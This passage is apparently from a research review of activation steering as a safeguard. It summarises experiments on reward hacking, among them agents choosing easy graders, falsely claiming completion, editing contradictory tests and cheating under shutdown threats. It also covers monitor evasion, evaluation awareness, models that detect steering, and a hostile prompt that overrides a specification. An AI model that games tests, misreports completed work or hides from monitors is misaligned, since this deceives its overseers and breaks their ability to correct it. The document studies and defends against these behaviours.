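Rescaling for activation length corrects part of this. When La Cava and Tagarelli reused their original multiplier on six tests of general ability, scores fell by 0.92 percent on average. Recalculating κ on the new prompts reduced the loss to 0.34 percent, though Ministral 8B did worse after rescaling.

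Rescaling cannot correct for a change in the task. The same researchers applied their vectors to decisions from another dataset, with two possible actions instead of three. They kept the layer and η = 0.10 but recalculated κ. The table shows the change in the probability of the moral choice, in percentage points.

| Model and aim | Original decisions | New decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, more moral | +17.1 | +5.6 |
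| Ministral 8B, more moral | +9.0 | +3.9 |
| Ministral 8B, less moral | −12.9 | −29.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, more moral | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, less moral | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Steering still shifted five of the eight models as intended in both directions, but the size of the effect changed greatly, and in OLMo 2 1B the effect was reversed. A developer who checked only the length of the added vector would not have detected these problems.

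Detectors and prompt formats also cause problems. Davaripour's detector caught 19 of 20 validation scenarios in which the model itself faced shutdown, but only 34 of 48 in the final test. Nelwan and Wicaksono's system needs newly trained predictors for each new prompt template.

### Calibrating in a new environment

These failures suggest a procedure for any developer who moves a steering vector to a new setting:

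1. Collect prompts and transcripts from the new environment, at its natural base rates, with extra examples of rare failures kept separate. Divide them into a set for building or adjusting the vector, a set for choosing the strength and a set for the final test. Keep variants of one scenario in the same set. La Cava and Tagarelli divided their 360 pairs of histories and decisions 180, 60 and 120.
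2. Measure typical activation lengths and projections at the layer to be steered, and convert strengths into shares.
3. Sweep a range of strengths that includes zero, and score the behaviour itself as well as the probe. La Cava and Tagarelli tried ten shares from 0.025 to 0.50. Stop where the output becomes repetitive or ignores the prompt.
4. Discard strengths that exceed a limit on lost ability, as in Raj's frontiers, and take the smallest of those that work about equally well.
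5. Freeze everything that affects the result: vector, layers, token positions, strength, gate, prompt template and sampling settings.
6. Run the final test once, beside the unsteered model and the best prompt. In La Cava and Tagarelli's final test, Llama 3.2 3B failed a check at its chosen strength, because under negative steering it gave the same answer letter too often.
7. Decide in advance what will trigger a new calibration. A new model version, prompt template or set of available actions should always do so. So should a marked change in activation lengths, in how often the gate opens or in the failure rate among regularly reviewed samples.

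If the setting fails the final test and the developer adjusts it, the next test needs new data. Otherwise, the developer gradually tunes the setting to the test set.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Even a perfect result on the final test leaves the failure rate uncertain. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

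q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that would allow in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The tests must be independent and must exercise the part of the system in question. Davaripour reports no changed answers in 192 control cases, but these were 96 scenarios, each shown in two answer orders. Counting scenarios instead of cases raises the upper bound on the rate of changed answers from 1.5 to 3.1 percent. The detector wrongly fired on only 8 scenarios, so the other 88 didn't test steering. Those 8 give an upper bound of 31 percent on how often steering changes an answer once the detector has misfired.

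Success rates are just as uncertain in small samples. Changing 2 of 84 answers is a rate of 2.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 8.3 percent if the cases were independent. All these intervals apply only to the environment where the tests were run, so a developer who changes the environment has to run new tests.

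## Does steering stop agents from exploiting their reward?

Reward hacking is hard to prevent with steering because it depends on both the model and its environment. An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly observes an environment and chooses its next action, and it can exploit a weak grader only if it has access to one. To prevent such exploits with steering, a developer needs a direction that affects the behaviour, a gate that turns steering on when an exploit is likely, and a steering strength that suits the environment. Several studies have tested some of these components on agents.

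### A household game with an easy grader

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) uses a modified version of ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to do household tasks. The modified game adds actions such as "choose easy grader" and "claim task complete", which can raise the agent's score even if it has not done the task. Researchers can therefore tell when the agent exploits its reward from the actions it takes, without a judge model.

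The experiment used five fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. Control was trained on ordinary data, and Hack was trained on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they are scored. Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50 were trained on mixtures with increasing shares of reward-hacking data.

A monitor read each agent's activations while the agent reasoned about its next action. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into features, and a small classifier turned the features into a score between 0 and 1. Wilhelm and Kao had trained the classifier to tell Hack's activations from Control's.

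| Version | Steps | Average score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 609 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 609 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 609 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hack | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.9% |

Hack had the highest score but exploited the game in only 1.9 percent of its steps, while Mix50 scored lower and exploited it in 45 percent. Mix10 scored much lower than Control but exploited the game far more often.

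The exploit rates may be double their true values. Together they imply about 368 exploits, but Wilhelm and Kao count only 184 in the same 7,322 steps in their prediction analysis. Halving every rate would not resolve the puzzle, because Mix50 would still exploit the game about 24 times as often as Hack.

Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high score as a latent disposition that leads to an exploit only when the situation allows one. For example, an agent disposed to choose an easy grader can't do so when none is available. This interpretation doesn't fully explain the gap between Hack and Mix50, because both played the same game with the same extra actions, though they may have reached different situations in it.

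The classifier's training suggests a simpler explanation. A high score means the activations resemble Hack's, so Hack was almost certain to score highest, no matter how rarely it exploited this game.

### Predicting the next action

A score that ranks models badly could still help to predict when a given model will exploit its reward. Wilhelm and Kao used logistic regression to estimate the risk that an agent's next action would do so. The regression used summaries of two measures taken during the agent's reasoning: the activation score and the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. It also used context, including the step number, the previous action, the reasoning budget and signs that an exploit was available.

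They measured success by average precision, which is high when the steps with the highest estimated risk precede risky actions. The table shows the gain over a random ranking for all bad actions and for exploits alone.

| Information used | Gain, bad actions | Gain, exploits | Exploits caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | +0.020 | +0.109 | 67.9% |
| Entropy | +0.102 | – | – |
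| Activation score and entropy | – | +0.131 | 61.4% |
| All internal measures and context | +0.164 | +0.111 | 60.3% |

The fuller set of information raised the gain in predicting bad actions from +0.020 to +0.164. But this category also includes invalid commands and moves that undo progress, and it covers 3,878 steps, compared with 184 exploits. For exploits, adding context gave no improvement over activation and entropy, and the activation score alone caught the most exploits when only a fifth of the steps could be flagged. The large gain is therefore better evidence that context helps predict invalid or counterproductive moves than that it helps predict reward hacking.

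The regression also pooled all five versions of the model. About three quarters of the exploits came from Mix50, which supplied only 8 percent of the steps, so a monitor that only recognised Mix50 would have beaten every result in the last column. Wilhelm and Kao kept each episode's steps together when they split the data for testing, but a monitor could still learn to recognise a version of the model.

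Results for Mix50 alone are more encouraging. At one reasoning budget, the activation score was higher for a step before an exploit than for another step 83 percent of the time. This was the best result among several budgets and sets of measures, and it involved only 39 exploits. Still, it suggests that changes in the score within one model can help predict exploits even when the average score is misleading.

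### Steering the same agents

Wilhelm and Kao then subtracted a reward-hacking direction from the activations, either at every step or only when a gating score crossed a threshold. The table shows the results of steering at every step with a strength of 0.25. The second column gives the drop in the score that agents earned without completing the task.

| Version | Fall in unearned score | Change in easy-grader choices | Change in false claims of completion |
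|---|---|---|---|
| Mix05 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mix10 | 2.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mix50 | 2.2 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Exploitation fell most in the two versions that had exploited the game most. This is some evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but the results are selected and lack sample sizes, error bars and a matched random control. A vector that only made the agent less active could also have reduced the unearned score.

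Constant steering gave the largest reductions, while gated steering was more selective but worked unevenly. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a deployed system would need context-aware gates and calibration for each environment. This is reasonable given the uneven results, but Wilhelm and Kao did not show that such a gate beats constant steering.

The scores above show why a gate based on activation alone could fail. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would open at Hack's average score but stay closed at Mix10's, although Mix10 exploited the game more often.

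The evidence also comes mostly from Qwen. The Llama versions listed for comparison never used an exploit, even after training on reward-hacking data. In Falcon, a third family of models, the control version used exploits in 4.3 percent of steps, while the Hack version never used one.

### Impossible coding tasks

Meek and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, which they had not trained to hack, on longer tasks. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which takes ordinary coding problems and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. One test might require f(2) to equal 4 while another requires it to equal 5. No honest solution can pass both, so any pass must involve a hack. A model can pass, for example, by editing the tests or by writing a function that counts its calls and changes its answer.

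Meek and colleagues began with 103 transcripts of Qwen working on impossible tasks, and 42 of the transcripts ended in a successful hack. The transcripts averaged about 80,000 tokens and had up to 120 turns. They used 24 of the hacked transcripts to build vectors and 8 to choose the layer and thresholds. They then tested each setting on 30 other impossible tasks and on the original, solvable versions of those tasks. They ran every task twice, which gave 60 runs on the impossible versions and 60 on the solvable ones.

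In the table, a cap with a lower threshold changes more tokens, and "constant" means adding the vector at every token of the model's reasoning.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference in means, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Difference in means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
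| Difference in means, constant, −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimised vector, constant, 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, constant, 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, constant, 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Hacking fell a lot, and it did so with several vectors and methods. Honest submissions also rose, so the steered model had not simply become worse at cheating or stopped submitting code.

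The apparent gain in ability is much less certain. The rise from 75 to 82 percent amounts to about 4 runs in 60, and the 90 percent confidence intervals, 65 to 83 and 72 to 88, overlap heavily. Slightly weaker and slightly stronger versions of the same vector gave solve rates of 77 and 72 percent. The safest conclusion is that the vector did not noticeably harm coding on these tasks.

The observed rate of zero is also uncertain. By the rule for clean tests given earlier, seeing no hacks in 60 independent runs would give a 95 percent upper bound of 4.9 percent on the true rate. But the 60 runs came from 30 tasks, each tried twice, so it is more cautious to count only 30, which raises the bound to 9.5 percent.

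### Did capping beat constant steering?

Capping is appealing because it makes smaller and more selective changes. Meek and colleagues also found that the highest projection over the last few tokens predicted a hack better than the average projection did, which is a reason to remove the peaks.

As in the household game, though, constant steering did at least as well as the more selective method, which here was capping. With the difference-in-means vector, both methods eliminated hacking in the test and solved similar shares of the original tasks. Meek and colleagues also built a vector from sentences in which the model cited the written specification. Setting a floor along this vector left hacking between 10 and 22 percent, while constant steering with it lowered hacking to 3 percent. Capping might still cause fewer side effects on other kinds of work, but these coding tasks could not show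 that.

### What the vectors may stand for

The main experiment had no matched random control, but Meek and colleagues reversed the sign of the difference-in-means vector in another test, where Qwen wrote short stories about a character facing an awkward question. The character lied in 33 percent of 120 stories without steering and in 56 percent with the strongest steering towards hacking. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports a link between the direction and dishonesty, but mainly for steering towards hacking.

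The direction contains something besides honesty. The sentences in which Qwen declined to hack often came just before it submitted its work. Meek and colleagues point out that steering away from hacking therefore also pushed the model towards finishing. On an impossible task, stopping early leaves less time to find a hack.

They also checked which tokens each vector promotes. The difference-in-means vector promoted "trick" and "disguised" in one direction and the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" in the other. The optimised vector for constant steering produced the best results, but it mostly promoted numerals and unrelated fragments. The researchers had trained it to make sentences such as "I should not reward hack" more likely and 108 sentences that committed to a hack less likely. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how Qwen normally decides to hack.

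### Moving to a second domain

Meek and colleagues next tried their vectors on 400 non-coding written tasks from School of Reward Hacks. Activations were distributed differently on these tasks, so the thresholds from the coding tasks no longer fitted. The researchers used 91 of the examples to choose new thresholds and steering strengths, then tested them on the other 309. A judge model labelled each answer as a hack, degenerate (broken or unusable text), or honest and complete.

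| Intervention | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Difference in means, constant, −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Original optimised vector, cap at −3 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Original optimised vector, constant, 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Retrained vector, constant, 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Retrained vector, constant, 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The vectors from coding still reduced hacking, which is good evidence that they were not specific to code. But the difference-in-means vector had to be at least three times as strong as for coding, and it removed only a third of the hacks.

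The best results required a new vector as well as a new strength. The original optimised vector promoted sentences about honestly submitting an attempt, which made little sense when there was nothing to submit. Meek and colleagues retrained it with sentences that only rejected hacking. The strongest setting then cut hacking to 6 percent, but 11 percent of answers were degenerate. Raising the strength from 24 to 28 halved the hacking rate but did little to increase the share of useful answers, because degenerate answers nearly doubled.

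The labels add further uncertainty. The same judge model, GLM-5, had labelled the sentences used to build the vectors. Its hack labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### The case against relying on prompts

The written specification reduced hacking to 2 percent without access to activations. It told Qwen to submit only genuine solutions, report impossible tests and prefer an honest failure. It also told Qwen to check its plan against these principles after every failed test.

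Meek and colleagues argue that such prompts are fragile. In long tasks, a system may shorten or summarise earlier text, and the model may give old instructions less weight. Several agents working together may also receive conflicting instructions. However, the specification worked well on the long coding tasks in their test, so their argument concerns conditions they did not test.

The researchers also tested a hostile instruction, adding a sentence to the user's message that said the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. Hacking rose again, undoing most of the specification's benefit. They didn't test the steering vectors the same way, so the experiment shows that the prompt is vulnerable but not that steering is more robust.

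Zhong and colleagues provide independent evidence that the effect of a prompt varies with the task. On short coding problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks under a loose prompt and on 1 percent under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On larger software projects, a similar strict prompt lowered cheating only from 66 to 54 percent.

Changing the environment was often more effective there. When GPT-5 was allowed to stop and flag a task for human attention, its cheating on the larger projects fell from 54 to 9 percent, although the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of that ability and prevented models from editing them, but models could still write code that recognised the tests. A developer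 who can remove the opportunity to cheat may need steering only for the exploits that remain.

### A useful direction and two useless probes

A smaller study separates predicting this kind of behaviour from controlling it. In the post *Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), an independent researcher gave Gemma 2 2B a coding problem after seven failed attempts and threatened to shut it down if the eighth failed. The model could cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified.

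The researcher built an authorisation direction from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. Steering strength was 10 percent of a typical activation's length. The table shows how often the model cheated in four of the scenarios, with 100 responses per setting. All four were presented to the model as authorised. The variable scenario used a direction built from a second set of stories.

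| Way to cheat | Against the direction | No steering | Along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report success to a web service | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| Set the "verified" variable | 34% | 76% | 66% |
| Copy a stored answer | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Write a pass into a database | 7% | 12% | 7% |

Steering against the direction lowered cheating by 5 to 45 percentage points in seven of nine main comparisons. Steering along it usually raised cheating, perhaps because the model became more likely to treat the shortcut as permitted. The direction had no clear effect on the database shortcut, so a change of scenario could leave a developer with no protection.

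The researcher also trained two probes on the model's responses and subtracted their directions from the activations. One probe predicted cheating. The next table shows how often two judge models found cheating before and after its direction was subtracted. Each rate comes from 30 to 50 responses.

| Scenario | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable, no other steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
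| Variable, with emotion steering | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Stored answer, with emotion steering | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero according to Sonnet and −9 points according to Opus, and nearly all of that drop came from one scenario. Steering along the second probe's direction had no consistent effect either. With so few responses, a change of 20 points in a single scenario could go unnoticed.

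The post argues that the results differed because adding a direction works but suppressing one does not. The experiments cannot establish this, because the successful and unsuccessful edits also differed in the source of the direction and the layer, and pushing against the authorisation direction is itself a subtraction. A fair test would apply both edits to both kinds of direction at the same layer. The results do add to earlier evidence that a direction can predict a behaviour without being a good way to prevent it.

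The study also shows how a probe can appear to predict cheating when it has only learned to recognise the situation. Probes on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 on new responses from conditions used in training, but about 0.50, or chance, on conditions left out of training. Wilhelm and Kao's pooled results would need a similar test, leaving out one version of the model at a time.

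We can't be confident in the exact cheating rates, because the judges disagreed on 28 of 100 responses. Their agreement on cheating was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only Sonnet judged the authorisation results. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the researcher's post under a rule against text written or edited with language models, which doesn't concern the quality of the experiments. The findings still need replication in other models.

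The effect of emotion steering in the same model did not transfer from one way of cheating to another. Steering towards "calm" and "confident" raised cheating with the variable from 26 to 44 percent but lowered cheating with the stored answer from 46 to 8 percent. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by contrast, reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" reduced reward hacking on impossible coding tasks and steering it towards "desperate" increased it. Under the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed even as it cheated more, so a monitor that checked only for distressed language could have missed the change.

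### Suppressing a direction during training

The steered models in all these experiments had fixed weights. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested what happens when a model can adapt to the steering. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning on coding problems and let the models rewrite the tests that determined their reward. They built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. It distinguished hacked from honest attempts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97).

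In one group of models, Wu and Tang capped the activations' projection onto this direction at zero during training. In another group, they left the activations unchanged and used the direction to reduce the reward for suspicious attempts.

| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Suppress the direction | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
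| Penalty from the direction | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Wu and Tang suggest that suppression had less effect because the model could learn during training to hack without using the blocked direction. They did not identify how it would do this, and a lower cap might have worked better, as it did for Meek and colleagues.

The size of the penalty helps to explain its success. Wu and Tang compared each attempt's shortcut score with the others for the same problem. If the score was z standard deviations above average, the reward r became:

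new reward = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^−z))

A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5. With z = 1, that reward falls to 0.94 at α = 1 and to −1.62 at α = 2, so hacking brings a net penalty only at the higher setting. In the experiment, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0 percent at α = 1 to 24.9 percent at α = 2.

A penalty needs only a direction that detects hacking, so it could work even where steering along that direction has little effect. But a model can keep its score low either by solving the task honestly or by hacking in a way the direction doesn't detect. Meek and colleagues warn that capable models can learn to hide information from monitors used in training, so they kept theirs out of training. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original, but they measured this in models trained without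 the penalty, which had no incentive to hide from it.

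## Can developers rely on steering in deployed systems?

A developer usually fixes a steering vector and its strength once, but users then write prompts that no calibration set contained. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested how well a fixed setting copes with this. For each steering method and model, they chose one strength on separate calibration questions and kept it for every later test. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. A setting had to pass three stages:

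1. **Control.** The average probability of the target answer had to reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy had to rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect could vary only slightly between inputs.
2. **Ability.** Accuracy on general tests could fall by at most 2 points.
3. **Robustness.** On the worst kind of altered input, the target answer had to keep at least 80 percent of its usual probability.

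Ding and colleagues altered some prompts by adding an extra rule or a statement that the model was taking part in an evaluation of steering. In others, they relabelled the answers from A and B to 1 and 2, translated the question into Chinese, or encoded it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. They also rebuilt the vectors from 5 to 15 percent of the original examples.

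No method passed all three stages in the main summary, which covers refusal in four older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In every model, contrastive activation addition passed the ability stage and a vector taken from a linear probe failed it. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control stage, and only contrastive activation addition in Gemma 7B passed the robustness stage.

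### What the surviving method survived

The table shows the probability of the target answer under contrastive activation addition. The last column is the Base64 probability divided by the ordinary steered probability.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | With a role | New labels | Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 64% |
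| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 83% |

When the questions were encoded in Base64, all four models fell to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Gemma passed because it started lowest, at 0.58, so its score of 0.48 was still 83 percent of its usual figure. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the test is weak evidence about steering. Comparing each result with the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions would help to settle this.

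A vector can also get a good robustness score after it has stopped working. Steering raised Qwen's probability only from 0.62 to 0.66, so Qwen would keep 94 percent of its steered probability even if the vector lost all its effect. Developers should instead measure the difference between the steered and unsteered model on each kind of altered input.

The milder changes had mixed effects. A role prompt strengthened the refusal result in three of the four models but lowered the result for a hallucination vector in Llama 2 7B from 0.78 to 0.67. These results are good evidence that the wording around a question changes a fixed vector's effect, but weaker evidence about how often steering would fail in a current product, because the models are old and answered only multiple-choice questions.

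### Can a model detect that someone is steering it?

Changed prompts can undermine a fixed setting, and so might the model's own reaction to the edit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, which concept it represented. The training examples included vectors for 500 concepts, random vectors and runs with no vector. The test used 121 new concepts.

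The best trained model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 percent of the vectors and named the right concept for 71.2 percent. No trained model reported a vector when there was none. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1 percent.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why detection should be possible by treating natural activations as a bell-shaped cloud. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction, the strength of the signal is:

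signal = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

When v lies along one of the cloud's principal axes, the signal is the size of the push divided by the standard deviation along that axis. A push of 6 is easy to detect where the standard deviation is 2, which gives a signal of 3, but hard to detect where it is 12, which gives a signal of only 0.5. By this formula, the off-manifold edits discussed earlier should be among the easiest to detect.

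However, the trained models did not learn to detect every unusual activation. Gemma 2 9B learned to detect one family of vectors. Its detection rate stayed high for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but was 1 percent for vectors from principal component analysis and zero for random directions.

Being able to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors that pushed each model towards a wrong answer to a factual question, and measured how often the model gave that answer.

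| Model | Vectors detected after training | Wrong answer before training | Wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the increase arose because the original models often wrote nonsense under very strong steering, which did not count as the wrong answer, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-32B complied with, without any steering, from 1 to 23 percent. A model fine-tuned for just as long on something else might therefore have become easier to steer too. The experiment shows that being able to detect steering does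 not automatically make a model resist it, but it does not show that detection makes a model easier to steer.

This is fairly reassuring for a developer who uses steering as a safeguard, because a model that can report the vector may still follow it. But nobody had trained these models to resist steering, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that explicit training might make them do so.

The result is more worrying for tests, because an auditor may steer a model to behave as if nobody were testing it, and a model that detects the vector could treat it as a sign of a test. The low detection rates before training suggest that such detection is uncommon in ordinary models, but those rates include only what the models reported. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work on open models in which the middle layers carried signs of an added vector but the final layers suppressed them. Auditors can check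 for this problem by adding unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing whether behaviour changes in the same way.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. They chose the steering strength for each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

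In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8 percent. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1 percent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers. The largest model recovered most often, but it also differed from the others in training and design, so size may not be the reason. The judge missed any recovery that the model did not announce.

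The off-topic text seems to be the main trigger for the restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of Llama, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model. About 95 percent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The model therefore does not need to detect the vector to restart, and steering makes the correction harder.

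Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using a different score from the one above:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points, and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Selection may explain some of the rest, because they took the corrections from episodes where the model had recovered but did not select the comparison texts this way.

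Twenty-six sparse-autoencoder features also contribute to restarts. Setting these features to zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the share with a successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Removing random features did not lower the recovery rate. Most of the behaviour remained, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

Steering used as a safeguard would probably trigger fewer restarts than these irrelevant vectors did. Steering against reward hacking, for example, can leave the answer on topic, so little in the text would prompt the model to start again. McKenzie and colleagues did not test safety-related steering, and they warn that a model cannot distinguish a helpful vector from a hostile one.

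An ordinary instruction can make a model recover much more often. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic, restarts rose to 31.7 percent and successful recoveries to 14.8 percent. Developers should therefore calibrate steering with the system prompt they will actually use. Researchers who use steering as a test should score the beginning of an answer separately from the whole, since a late recovery can hide a strong initial effect.

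### How developers use steering in audits

Anthropic steers its models in audits before release, mainly to find out how they behave when they are less aware of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes such an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers steered the model along sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, and along directions found by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested.

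*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's results for a later model. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

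One interpretation is that ordinary tests make a model look slightly safer than it will be in use. Anthropic raises a second possibility, that thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing the thought would remove a useful defence. A third is that steering may damage the model more generally, since even random vectors can weaken refusal. Matched random controls can help rule out the third explanation but can't distinguish between the first two.

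Steering may also hide a model's awareness of being tested more than it removes it. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but reduced its unspoken awareness much less. An auditor who reads only the transcripts could therefore overestimate how well the steering worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extends this approach to grader awareness, which is a model's belief that its work will be graded. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic also uses steering to check interpretability findings, as in its experiments with emotion vectors and reward hacking.

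Researchers auditing a model can use edits that would be unacceptable in a product, because they can steer a separate copy of the model, compare it with the original and discard broken answers before any user sees them.

### Steering during training

Steering a model during training can avoid some of the problems of steering it after deployment. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait, they add the vector for that trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it the trait.

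Adding the sycophancy vector during training supplies a change that training would otherwise make to the weights. Suppose the training data favor answers that need a projection of 5 onto the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 2. Training would normally change the weights until they supplied the missing 3. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights need to change less. When the developer then removes the vector, the projection returns to about 2.

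The finished model runs without steering, so it needs no gate or extra computation. The method still depends on finding the right vector before training, and it does not protect against a trait nobody anticipated.

### A safeguard that Anthropic replaced

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 nearly provided a confirmed case of steering in a public product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. One was meant to stop people from using the model to develop competing frontier models.

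thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the original system card announced that Anthropic would modify queries and use steering in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, lists three methods from that card (changing the prompt, steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of weights) and puts the affected share at about 0.03 percent of traffic. These accounts do not establish which method Anthropic used on users' requests, so they do not confirm that steering ran in the product.

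Anthropic replaced the safeguard within days, after strong public criticism. Fable 5 now passes such requests to a weaker model and tells the user, or blocks them if they come through the API. The revised card describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The card also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

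Critics objected to the secrecy, so the replacement is not evidence that steering failed technically. Switching models does have a practical advantage, because users can see that a different model answered, while an answer altered by steering may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Why probes are easier to deploy

The evidence that developers use activation probes in products is much firmer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so running them cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check each request.

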